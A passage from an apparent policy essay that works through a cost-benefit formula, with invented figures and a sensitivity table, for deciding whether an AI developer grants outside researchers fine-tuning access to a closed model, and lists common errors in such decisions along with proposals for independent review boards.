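$$\text{net benefit} = sV - C - pH, \qquad p^{*} = \frac{sV - C}{H}$$

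The project is worth approving if *p* is below the break-even value *p*\*. In an invented example, the answer is worth $5 million, 80% of that would be lost without access, the developer's cost is $0.5 million, and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. *p*\* is then 0.035%, or about 1 in 2,900.

If the team worked from its own offices with an unfiltered model, *p* might be 0.1%. The expected damage would be $10 million and the net benefit −$6.5 million, so the developer should refuse. If on-site supervision cut *p* to 0.01%, the expected damage would be $1 million and the net benefit +$2.5 million. The table starts from the supervised case and changes one input at a time.

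| Change | Net benefit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +$2.5 million | Approve |
| The developer's cost doubles | +$2.0 million | Approve |
| The answer is worth half as much | +$0.5 million | Approve |
| Only 20% of the value would be lost without access | −$0.5 million | Refuse |
| The added chance is ten times higher | −$6.5 million | Refuse |
| The damage is ten times greater | −$6.5 million | Refuse |

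The decision depends most on *p*, the added chance of an attack. A developer can estimate its costs to within a factor of two, but its estimate of *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which is enough to reverse the decision. Time is therefore better spent comparing the model with open-weight ones to improve that estimate than working on the budget.

The calculation stops being useful for the worst cases. If an attack could do $1 trillion of damage, the break-even chance falls to about 1 in 290,000, and nobody can estimate a risk that small. (It is also wrong to increase *H* alone, because an answer that warned of such an attack would be worth far more than $5 million.) For harm on that scale, a developer can reasonably set an upper limit on the risk it will accept, whatever the expected benefit.

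Given these numbers, the developer should refuse the training and offer supervised testing. It should reconsider the request after six months, or sooner if an open-weight model catches up in biology.

### How decisions go wrong

The simplest mistake is to give different kinds of request the same answer. A rule against all fine-tuning on unfiltered data would block the flawed-code study to prevent a danger that only the biology study presents. Williams and colleagues see a similar problem in regulation. A single rule is unlikely to work well for all the many and varied people who modify AI models, and making the original developers responsible for modifications may lead those developers to restrict too much. The opposite mistake is to approve everything from a trusted team, including proposals nobody has read.

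Developers can also mistakenly count the whole risk instead of the part that access adds. Suppose there is already a 0.05% chance of someone on the biology team mounting an attack with an open-weight model, and access to the closed model would raise it to 0.06%. Access adds 0.01 percentage points, which gives the +$2.5 million above. A reviewer who enters 0.06% instead gets −$2.5 million and refuses a project worth approving. But ten such projects would together add about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer with an upper limit on risk has to count them together.

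The third mistake is to let the developer judge the value alone. A developer pays for the staff and takes much of the blame if something goes wrong, while most of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. If only a tenth of the benefit in the biology example went to the developer, it would gain $0.4 million and spend $0.5 million, so it would refuse even if the risk were zero. Commercial incentives can also make a developer too willing to grant access. Kembery and Reed warn that a company may favour a kind of access because it brings in paying customers, even if it also makes malicious users more capable. Applicants are also biased, since they get the publication and would bear little of the damage.

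Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's research should weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each project. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as research and how to treat applicants fairly would be hard. They also consider an outside organisation to mediate between developers and researchers, though it would have to avoid breaking competition law or making it too hard for newcomers to do AI research. A developer that isn't ready for either could start by having one outsider, with no stake in the company or the project, estimate each study's value before its staff estimate the drawbacks.
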